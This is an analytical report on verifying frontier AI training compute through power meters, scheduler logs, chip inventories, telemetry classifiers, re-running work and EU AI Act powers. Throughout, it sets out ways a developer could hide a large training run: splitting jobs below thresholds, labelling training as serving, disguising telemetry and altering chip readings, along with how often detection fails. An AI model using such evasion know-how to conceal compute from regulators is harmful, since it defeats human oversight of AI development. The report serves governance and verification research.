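Scher and Thiergart argue that advances in distributed training will let many data centers "effectively act as one," which undermines any rule that exempts small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so eight such sites together could pass 10²⁶. They expect large runs to happen mostly in a few large data centers if there are no restrictions, but think a state evading a treaty might spread its training widely. They therefore think verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

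They also consider limiting the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, such as 128 accelerators with fast connections to each other and a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers but not conventional training gradients. Google's results make such a limit harder to set, but they don't defeat it. A run on 100,000 chips would need about 780 groups, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested at most 16.

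Koopmanschap and Barten answer part of Scher and Thiergart's objection. They argue that small sites are harder to find, but that known ones only become more expensive to monitor, because the verifier can measure power and network traffic at each site. Their argument covers only AI accelerators, and they leave open whether outside measurements can cover every older chip that lacks built-in security. They reason that such monitoring would be sufficient but haven't tested it.

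A hyperscaler's sites are mostly known, so meters can still measure the electricity used by a run split among them, unless part of the run uses capacity the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities.

A run spread over computers on the public internet is a less immediate concern. Epoch AI finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to reach the computing scale of frontier runs this decade. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also expects governments will be able to track who trains frontier models, but warns that reinforcement learning could make that harder.

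### Comparing sites over the same hours

A verifier needs readings from all of a company's sites, timed by synchronized clocks. The clocks should agree to within about a tenth of a second for the verifier to compare one-second rhythms. Signal travel time is too short to matter, since light crosses 700 miles of fiber in about 6 milliseconds.

Simultaneous alarms are not enough to link two sites. Suppose a verifier meters 29 sites, the number of locations on Microsoft's list, and each site has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each five-minute window. Honest sites would then produce about 84 false alarms a day. Even if the alarms were independent, two sites would raise false alarms in the same window about 12 times a day, because 29 sites form 406 pairs. The verifier would have to check whether the rhythms in the two sites' electricity use stay aligned for much longer than chance would allow.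 No one has published a test of this on real sites.

Comparing slower readings across sites can also help, and hourly utility data would be enough. If the load before dawn rises by a similar percentage at five sites in the same week, and falls back at all five three months later, a single run is one possible explanation. A popular new product could also raise the load at all five together, but that load would be less likely to fall everywhere at once. This comparison works whether or not the sites exchange results at every iteration.

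The comparison fails if some sites are missing. Microsoft, for example, used 21 TWh outside the data centers it owns, an average of 2.4 GW over the year. If most of that is leased computing, a verifier with meters only at the sites Microsoft owns could miss an entire 1 GW run, so the leased buildings need meters too.

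## What would job schedulers and accelerator logs show an auditor?

Scheduler records would show how many chips each job used, for how long and for whom, none of which an electricity meter can measure. An auditor (a verifier who can read the company's own records) could compare the chip-hours recorded with the chip-hours available across all the company's accelerators, and ask the company to explain the difference. If a company with 100,000 H100s couldn't explain 12% of its chip-hours over three months, the auditor could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵. This conclusion holds only if the records are true and complete.

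### How a job gets its chips

Google and Meta wrote their own schedulers, Borg and MAST, and many other companies use the open-source Kubernetes. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, describe how a scheduler assigns TPUs to Google's internal work. In outline, a job goes through four steps:

1. An engineer or a program asks for a number of chips of a certain type, sometimes in a particular arrangement or location.
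2. The scheduler finds room. The job can't start until every chip it asked for is free, so the scheduler may have to rearrange other jobs to clear a large enough block.
3. The job loads its software and starts computing. A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's current state.
4. The job ends because it has finished, because a machine has failed, or because the scheduler needs the chips for more urgent work. A training job can later resume from its last checkpoint.

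A scheduler's record of a training job might show that research team A started a high-priority job on 4,096 H100s at 09:10 on 3 March, and that it stopped at 02:40 on 19 March after a hardware failure.

A long training run can leave many job records. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, hardware in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails about every 30 minutes. That is more than 4,000 failures in 90 days, and each can end one record and start another. An auditor therefore has to join records even when nobody has deliberately split the run.

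*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) analyzes 40.1 million of the job records that Alibaba has published. Each record gives the GPU model, the number of GPUs requested, the type of job and of AI model, the priority, the duration, the wait before the job started and the machine it ran on. In 52.7% of the records, the job held its GPUs but never became ready to compute, because its software never finished loading and starting. That is a share of records, not hours, so it doesn't mean that half of Alibaba's capacity was wasted. But an auditor who counts every assigned hour as an hour of computing will overestimate how much a company computed, which is the safer error if the aim is to rule out a hidden run.

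The job summaries also omit some idle time. High-priority users at Alibaba can temporarily release their GPUs and keep their place on the machine. Only a separate hourly table records these releases, so an auditor would need it as well as the summaries.

Some schedulers record much less. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to study language model serving using the job history of a shared cluster. The history included each job's utilization and how it ended, but not the model, number format or output speed. Out of 500,000 jobs, the researchers could identify only 903 as serving a language model with a common program. To protect privacy, they did not read the job scripts, which contain users' commands. Google evidently labels its jobs in more detail, since Wongpanich and colleagues can compare training with serving across its fleet.

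### What else the machines record

The idea of using such data for regulation comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that cloud companies keep records on AI developers and check their claims, much as banks do with customers' transactions. The last column of the table draws on the paper's survey of what these companies already collect about customers.

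| Record | What it could show an auditor | Does a cloud provider have it for customers' jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chips rented and hours used | Yes |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Which machines worked together | Yes |
| Chip utilization and memory traffic | How hard the chips worked | Some providers do |
| Checkpoints | Whether a job was changing a model | Not the contents |
| Tokens served or billed | How much serving took place | Only for services it runs itself |
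| Code and training data | What the job computed | No |

Traffic between chips is useful because it doesn't depend on how the job was labeled. If 20,000 chips exchange data at every iteration, they are working on the same computation. Checkpoints help separate training from serving, because only a training run would leave a series of them in the company's storage. Each checkpoint of a model with 2 trillion 16-bit parameters would take up at least 4 terabytes.

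A language model divides text into tokens, which are words and parts of words. Companies charge customers by the token, so they have a commercial reason to count tokens carefully.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how developers should estimate training compute. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so they need a common method. One option starts from the hardware:

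*training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilization*

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 hours of A100 time. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% utilization, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

The other option starts from the model. For most large language models, it reduces to:

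*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Erben and colleagues divide the six operations per parameter for each token into about two for processing the token and about four for working backwards to find out how each parameter should change. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

An auditor can check the two methods against each other, as with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. If all 16,384 of Meta's H100s ran for the full 90 days, the hardware formula gives the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilization. That is plausible, because language model training typically achieves 20 to 60%. A utilization of 5% or 120% would have meant that one of the declared numbers was wrong.

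The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

Utilization is the easiest input to get wrong because the word has two meanings. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organization uses to develop language models, where jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median GPU utilization of 98.4%. That figure is the share of time the chips were busy. The Commission's formula needs the speed the chips reached as a share of their peak speed, and this share is much lower. An auditor who used 98.4% instead of 35% would overstate the amount of computing almost threefold.

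Google tracks the reasons for lost time separately. It multiplies the share of time in which a job has all its chips, the share of that time in which it makes progress, and its speed as a percentage of the ideal for that program. If these were 90%, 85% and 45%, the product would be 34%. An auditor who had all three figures could see whether a low product came from waiting, interruptions or slow code.

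The number format also matters, because the Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If the format isn't in the logs, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest one, which may overestimate the total number of operations.

The legal definition of training compute also doesn't match the scheduler's labels. When developers assess whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, they must include the compute used to generate private training data, which would probably look like batch serving in the scheduler's records. If they generate 100 examples and keep the best 10, all 100 count. Exploratory research and failed experiments don't count, although they look like training in the records.

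### Reconciling a fleet

Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s at one site, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. The auditor sorts the scheduler's records into categories and subtracts each category's chip-hours from that total. The last column shows how much computing could have been done in each category if all its chip-hours had gone to training at 35% of 16-bit speed.

| Use | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Share | FLOP if all training |
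|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 20,000 for 60 days | 28.8 million | 13% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving users | 45,000 for 90 days | 97.2 million | 45% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Research experiments | 18,000 for 90 days | 38.9 million | 18% | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Idle, starting up or in repair | 12,000 for 90 days | 25.9 million | 12% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| No record | | 25.2 million | 12% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

An auditor can easily check the declared run. If the company says it trained a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the hardware estimate.

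An auditor could not rule out a hidden training run in the 25.2 million accelerator-hours without a record. At 35% utilization, those hours could have supplied 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the EU's threshold. At 60%, the top of the usual range, they could have supplied 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too little for a run of 10²⁶.

The auditor then looks for ordinary explanations. Delivery notes might show that 8,000 of the chips arrived halfway through the quarter, so they were unavailable for 8.6 million of the hours. The company might also have rented 5,000 chips to a cloud customer whose hours are recorded in a different billing system, which accounts for another 10.8 million. That customer could have performed 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips in the quarter, so the auditor would have to ask about its work too.

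This leaves 5.8 million hours, enough for a training run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilization or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 60%. To rule out a run above the EU threshold at 60% utilization, the auditor would have to reduce the remaining hours to below 4.7 million, or about 2% of the fleet's time.

Where and when the hours are missing also matters. If the 5.8 million hours are spread evenly, each chip is missing 58 hours, which maintenance could explain, and nobody could train a large model in such scattered gaps. But the same total could also come from 2,700 neighboring chips with no records for the whole quarter, which would leave room for a continuous run.

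The auditor also needs to check the labels, because hours labeled as serving or research could hide larger training runs than the remainder could. Token counts allow a rough check on the serving hours. If the company's main model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Assuming the serving chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, they would have processed about 170 trillion tokens in the quarter. If the company had billed or logged only 20 trillion, the auditor would ask what the chips had been doing. Real serving speeds vary enough that only a large gap would be suspicious.

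Among research jobs, the auditor can start with the biggest. On the SAKURAONE cluster, a minority of large jobs used most of the resources, so reading a small fraction of the records could cover most of the chip-hours.

At a hyperscaler, the records have to account for a much larger share of the chip-hours. Google DeepMind's estimated 1.58 million H100-equivalents would provide 3.4 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 60% utilization needs 47 million, or 1.4% of the total. To rule out such a run from the totals alone, an auditor would have to account for 98.6% of the hours, or 99.86% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the records by building and by week makes the task easier, as it does with electricity.

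### What a cloud provider can tell about a customer

Heim and colleagues had in mind a customer like the one with 5,000 chips in the example. A provider can't read the customer's code or data, but it can use its billing and maintenance records to estimate what type of work the customer is doing and how much computing it takes.

The amount of computation is simpler to estimate. The provider multiplies the speed of the rented chips by the hours and an assumed utilization, which gives the most that any single job could have used. Measurements from the chips and the network can narrow this estimate. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. The Commission's formula, with the H100's 16-bit speed, gives about 38,000. A regulator would need to settle the assumptions before using such figures to decide which customers to check.

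To identify the type of work, a provider could look for the usual features of frontier training, such as tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, steady utilization, regular data exchanges between the chips, and little internet traffic. In six interviews with cloud companies, Heim and colleagues learned that the companies often already collect such data to improve their services.

Software can also learn to recognize the type of work. Classifiers that other researchers trained on data from an MIT computing center were 95% accurate at distinguishing jobs that used ten kinds of AI model. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high, since a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs a year would misjudge about 50, and each false alarm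 could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the measurements, and following up on unclear cases.

A customer who rents a large block of machines may run its own scheduler on them, so the provider's records might show only that one company held 16,000 GPUs for six months. The customer could have used them to train one large model or a hundred small ones, or to serve models. To find out, the provider would have to check which machines exchanged data.

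### Runs divided into smaller jobs

A developer could divide a large run into jobs that each stay below a reporting threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid a report and propose a two-stage method for detecting it.

In the first, the provider compares each job with limits on total operations, operations per second, and the speed of connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. Where the law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the suggested limit on total operations is 10²⁴, so that the provider also notices the pieces of a larger run.

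In the second stage, the provider adds up each customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, the provider flags the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist would set the limit on the rate so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three years or more to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. Dividing the run into consecutive jobs wouldn't help, because the rate would stay the same. They also argue that disguising a job can only add work to it, so disguise can't bring a run below the limits.

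A rate limit this low would flag many honest users at a large cloud company. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years averages about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which some 3,000 H100s can deliver at 35% utilization. Under the rule, a customer who used that many chips for one afternoon would qualify for inspection. Those 3,000 chips are only 0.2% of Google DeepMind's estimated capacity, and a company of that size probably runs many jobs that large every week. This weakens Seferis and Fist's argument that false alarms are acceptable because few companies can pay for frontier training.

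The method works better against runs spread over several sites. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on exchanged data a few orders of magnitude below what conventional training needs. If each site sends a 2-trillion-parameter model every five seconds for 90 days, it sends about 6,000 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). A limit a thousand times lower would be 6 petabytes. A site that sent the model only once every two minutes would still send about 260 petabytes, far above the limit.

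They concede that the method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently. When they wrote, published experiments with infrequent exchange of updates had reached about 1 billion parameters. Google later trained a model twelve times that size across four regions, though its sites still exchanged updates regularly. The limits on computing would also need regular revision as training methods become more efficient.

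Combining jobs from different accounts also depends on identity checks that show who is behind each account, and on cloud companies sharing reports with each other or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist assume both. They present an argument and two algorithms but no test on real logs, so nobody knows how many runs the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### When the company trains its own model

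When a customer rents chips, the provider and the customer have opposite interests in the record, because the provider loses money on any hours it fails to record and the customer overpays if it records too many. Heim and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible for customers to alter billing data to avoid monitoring. A cloud company can therefore provide fairly independent evidence about a customer's run.

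That protection disappears when Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, or Meta trains a model in its own data centers. No outside customer can dispute a bill, and the company under audit writes the records. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover computing that a company provides to itself, so that it can't avoid them by calling the use internal. Erben and colleagues point out that a check through the cloud provider is worth less when the provider and the developer work closely together or are the same company. Microsoft and OpenAI fall somewhere in between. They are separate companies with a contract, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in OpenAI's success.

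An in-house run is easier to audit in one respect, because the company knows the model's number of parameters and the amount of training data. An auditor could ask for an estimate based on those figures and another from the hardware formula, then compare the two. A cloud provider can use only the hardware formula, since it knows nothing about the design of its customer's model.

### What the records settle, and what they expose

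Records can answer several questions that electricity readings leave open:

| What the meter shows | What remains unclear | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A flat load, day and night | Training, batch serving or research | Job types, checkpoints, traffic between chips |
| A sudden rise in load | New machines or a new run | Installation dates, start times of jobs |
| Several sites busy in the same months | One run or several | Owners of the jobs, traffic between sites |
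| A one-second rhythm | The size of the run | Number of chips in each job |

A full set of job records would also reveal private information, including who a cloud company's customers are, how much each one spends and when its work peaks. The records could also reveal the size of the company's own next model and the date when its training ends. Heim and colleagues warn that some readings from individual servers could expose details of a customer's data, even though the readings don't include the data itself.

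Seferis and Fist suggest some simple protections, such as having providers report only on the few customers large enough to train a frontier model and use code numbers instead of names. Erben and colleagues regard hardware records as less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its training data, which is one reason they recommend the hardware formula to regulators. They would also accept averages for a whole cluster, partly because logs from 100,000 GPUs are unwieldy.

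In the example, though, an auditor who saw only that 3% of the hours had no record couldn't have told scattered repairs from 2,700 neighboring chips missing all quarter. As a compromise, the auditor could start with weekly totals for each building and ask for records of individual machines only where the totals leave a gap. Most customers' jobs would then stay private, and the company would have a reason to keep its totals complete.

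## How could an auditor trust records that the company keeps?

An auditor could trust a company's records only as far as they match evidence outside the company's control. Counting the chips can reveal hours that the logs leave out, and re-running a sample of the declared work can expose false labels. Readings signed by the chips would be hard to alter. Auditors could count chips and interview staff today, but most of the other checks need years of development.

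The simplest audits depend on the company's own data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how much computing each customer used, either to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The cloud company would compile the logs, bills and usage readings behind each report, so it could change them before anyone outside saw them.

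### How a log can fail

A log can lack entries for chips that were working. It can mislabel a job, for example by listing a training run as serving. Its readings, such as a chip's power or utilization, can also differ from what the sensors measured. Honest mistakes can cause any of these errors.

An auditor can easily detect whether a company has edited its log after the fact. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a method for a different field that would also suit scheduler logs. The company calculates a hash for each entry, which is a short code that changes if even one character of the entry does. It then combines the hashes in pairs until a single one remains, and sends that one to the auditor every day. If the company later deletes or edits an entry, its log no longer matches the hash that the auditor holds. In a log of a million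 entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is there. Public logs of websites' security certificates already work this way.

A log can be false even if no one has altered it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model, and it checks for alteration and falsehood separately. During the work, the provider sends the customer hashes of intermediate results. The customer later picks parts of the job, confirms that the stored data match the hashes, and then checks that the provider did the computation honestly.

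### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" for checking a company's or a state's declarations. Their paper covers declarations of all kinds, so the third column of the table is an inference about scheduler logs.

| Layer | How it works | Log failures it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of what they ran | All three | Common in chips, but probably hackable |
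| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Missing entries, wrong labels | Needs new hardware and analysis methods |
| Outside sensors | Meters measure the chips while trusted computers re-run some of the work | All three | Needs new sensors and analysis methods |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | All three | Ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Staff answer an auditor's questions | All three | Ready, effectiveness unclear |
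| National intelligence | States spy on each other | All three | In use by states, effectiveness unclear |

Several of these ideas go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. The proposal included tracking chips, logging on the chips themselves, and re-running parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues extend the re-running to serving, which matters because a large cloud company could hide a training run among its serving hours.

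A company hiding a violation would do so in the part of its declaration that auditors check least well, so Baker and colleagues judge a scheme by its weakest part. They also warn that small gaps in several parts can add up to a large violation.

### Missing entries

A chip inventory gives the auditor a total that the logs have to match. The auditor can compile it from chipmakers' sales records, delivery notes and an on-site count, without using the scheduler. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible to track chips from the factory because so few firms make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

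Outside estimates can't replace these records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could attribute 3.36 million frontier AI chips only to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, but they should choose which ones to examine from the racks, not from the company's list. If 2% of the chips in a building are missing from the list, 228 chips chosen at random would include at least one of them 99% of the time. Baker and colleagues would also borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks a facility's design for hidden rooms, partly during construction. Data center inspectors would look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators as well.

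This check needs little new technology for chips that companies buy from now on. Chips already in use are harder to check, because inspectors would have to determine where they are and who owns them after the fact.

Traffic entering and leaving a data center is another source of evidence the scheduler doesn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all of it where the site connects to the outside world. An auditor could then compare the recording with the prompts and answers in the company's serving records. This would not reveal chips at a site the company had not declared.

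### Wrong labels

The auditor can test a label by repeating some of the work. For a declared training run, the company hands over its code, data and checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighboring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one with the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. To check serving, the auditor runs a random sample of stored prompts through the declared model and compares the answers with the stored ones.

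A 90-day run with a checkpoint every hour has 2,160 segments. If 5% of them were false, an auditor who re-ran 90 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false segment, and would use about 4% of the run's computing.

The results may differ slightly even if the company is honest. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change the answer. In a format that keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. GPUs often vary the order because it is faster. Baker and colleagues suggest serving models using whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the problem, or using hardware that always adds in the same order, as Google did when it trained the first Gemini models.

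A false record built to pass the test is harder to rule out. Auditors can require the company to train on its data in a random order that the company can't choose, and can test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. Baker and colleagues consider these strong defenses but note that experiments with them have been limited. The order also can't be fixed in advance in reinforcement learning when the model generates its training data during training.

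Software that reads the chips' telemetry can check many more jobs, though less thoroughly. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training.

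They then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognize them. To simulate an operator using an unfamiliar disguise, they tested the classifier on each kind after training it on all the others. It detected 43 to 87% of the hardest disguises, designed with full knowledge of the classifier's previous version. It did better when a job used several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with up to eight GPUs.

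At a 3% error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,400 of 45,000 serving chips at any moment, so an auditor would have to combine its results over days and across chips, as with the probes. Nobody has tested the classifier on a run with thousands of chips.

Similar readings can also be used to estimate how much computing a run used. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher ran 88 training programs on two V100s, Nvidia chips two generations older than the H100. The researcher calibrated estimators on two thirds of the programs and tested them on the rest. A formula that used power, memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network reduced it to 10.4%.

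The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An underestimate that large would make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP look like one of 5.9 × 10²⁵, so an auditor enforcing a 10²⁶ limit would have to investigate every run that appeared larger than that. Even that margin might be too small, because the same person designed the estimator and the disguises, and because every program used the same 16-bit format, although number format changes the energy per operation more than any other factor.

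### Altered readings

Both methods depend on true readings, and telemetry normally reaches an auditor through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold for a company that owns its hardware only if the chips have three protections:

- The monitor reads the counters through a path that the operator can't tamper with.
- The chip signs each reading with a secret key built into its hardware, so the auditor can tell whether anyone has changed it.
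- Secure boot, which lets a machine start only approved software, protects the monitoring program itself.

An auditor can trust a signed record only as much as they trust whoever holds the signing key. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that signs a record of each training job, including the model and the data, with a single key that the training platform manages. If the company under audit owned the platform, the signature would prove only that the company had issued the record.

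Many AI chips already have secure boot, but Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a determined operator. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip in 2020, and researchers found 55 flaws in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that this approach needs more research before regulators could rely on it. It reports that the protected mode on current GPUs doesn't yet work across several chips, but frontier training runs use thousands.

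A sensor outside the chip avoids these problems. In the tests described earlier, Kimpson and colleagues used a facility's power draw to detect at least 96% of simulated runs, and Kimpson's single-chip test flagged nearly all prohibited training. The auditor has to protect the sensor instead. Baker and colleagues suggest sealed cases that show signs of tampering, cameras, and surprise inspections of a random sample. Inspectors could read the devices on site while company staff watch, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities.

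### People who know

Large training runs involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Anyone who relabeled a job or edited a log would know about it, so staff could reveal any of the three failures.

Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls, where they could compare the company's declarations with what they know of their own work. An engineer whose team used 20,000 chips in March would notice a declaration that listed 5,000. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a longer visit couldn't reveal who was a whistleblower. Rewards could also encourage employees to report discrepancies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

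These programs need no new technology, but a company could confine a secret project to a few loyal people. As AI systems take over more engineering work, fewer employees will know what a company is training.

### One month at one building

Suppose a company declares 50,000 H100s in one building and says that they only serve users. Over a 30-day month, the auditor collects three figures:

- **Inventory:** delivery notes and a count on site show 52,000 chips, which provide 37.4 million chip-hours.
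- **Logs:** the scheduler's records account for 36.0 million chip-hours, 24.0 million of them busy and 12.0 million idle.
- **Meter:** the auditor's meter on the servers' power supply shows 21,000 MWh.

The inventory exposes 2,000 chips that don't appear in the logs, or 1.4 million chip-hours.

To use the meter, the auditor needs to know how much power a chip draws. According to measurements by Vercellino and colleagues, an H100 with its share of the server draws about 700 watts when busy and 105 when idle. At those rates, the hours in the logs would use 18,060 MWh, which is 2,940 MWh less than the meter shows. If the 2,000 extra chips were busy all month, they would account for 1,008 MWh of the difference. The other 1,930 MWh would mean that chips were busy for about 3.2 million of the hours that the logs mark as idle.

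Together, these 4.7 million hours could support a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilization, or 10²⁵ at 60%. But serving alone could explain the whole excess, even with the extra chips switched off, if it drew 820 watts per chip instead of 700. The auditor could check this by re-running some of the declared work on metered chips.

The 24.0 million hours that the company labeled as serving are a bigger concern, because they could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inventory and the meter might match the logs even if the label were false. To check the label, the auditor would have to re-run a sample of the serving work, use a telemetry classifier or talk to staff.

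| Evidence | Mismatch it exposes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Chips without log entries | The company has chips at an undeclared site, which the logs and the meter miss too |
| Outside meter | Work during hours marked idle, false power readings | The auditor is wrong about how much power the declared work uses |
| Re-running work | Jobs that can't produce the declared results | The company supplies data and code designed to pass |
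| Telemetry classifier and FLOP estimate | Training labeled as serving, runs larger than declared | Someone alters the chips' readings, which misleads both |
| Staff | Anything they witnessed | Few people know, and they stay silent |

A classifier and a FLOP estimate that agree with each other are therefore weaker evidence than a classifier and an outside meter that agree.

### What the auditor has to see

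The auditor needs to see the list of chips, their locations and their usage totals. The model's parameters, the code and users' prompts are much more sensitive. The auditor's computers have to process them to re-run the work, but the auditor doesn't have to see them.

Baker and colleagues propose using a small trusted cluster to verify such records. The verifier would supply and operate the machines, while the company would guard the surrounding room and check everything that left it, which might be only a pass or fail result.

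The company must keep users' prompts until the auditor has drawn a sample, but some AI companies promise certain customers not to store any. The company could keep prompts for only a few days, or large customers could store their own. The auditor could also choose the sample from a list of hashes, so that the company keeps only the chosen prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of serving.

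Companies may also worry that sensors could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides agree on simple, open designs and keep the devices off the internet. The telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari use is easier to accept because it doesn't include a model's parameters or training data.

States have stronger objections, because their armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same data centers. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may feel less safe. A list of data centers could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

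### How long the checks would take to build

Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data center computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious work (their summary table uses five). One scheme they describe would require special-purpose verification devices in data centers and a shared data center that both sides had inspected and could use for confidential tests.

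Baker and colleagues propose starting with prototypes and pilot programs, then having expert attackers try to defeat the designs, and only then manufacturing them in quantity. They give no date for completing this work. Funding for such research has been small. They count $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and an expected $2 to 10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

These estimates concern agreements between states, where the verifier can't trust the chipmaker either. A national regulator auditing Meta could treat Nvidia as an independent supplier and might rely on signed readings from its GPUs sooner. Google designs its own TPUs, including the hardware that would sign the readings, so an auditor there would need outside sensors or an independent review of the chip's design.

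## Who has the right to inspect these records today?

As of December 2026, probably nobody outside a large cloud company has a routine right to read its scheduler records. The European Commission can demand information from AI developers and might be able to ask for such records in a particular case. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies chose them and decide what they see, which is mostly models and safety tests.

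### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act puts a model in its highest-risk class, "systemic risk", once training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or of learning that the model will pass it. Companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing to a run in advance, according to one of the Act's introductory paragraphs. But the notification comes from the company itself, and a company hiding a run wouldn't send one.

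Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the Commission can use Article 91 to require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to demonstrate compliance, and can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

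Whether Article 91 covers scheduler records depends on what the Commission is trying to establish. If a provider declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, the Commission could argue that it needs the job records to check the figure. Article 92 lets the Commission ask for access to the model, including source code. Neither article mentions entering a data center, reading a power meter or counting chips.

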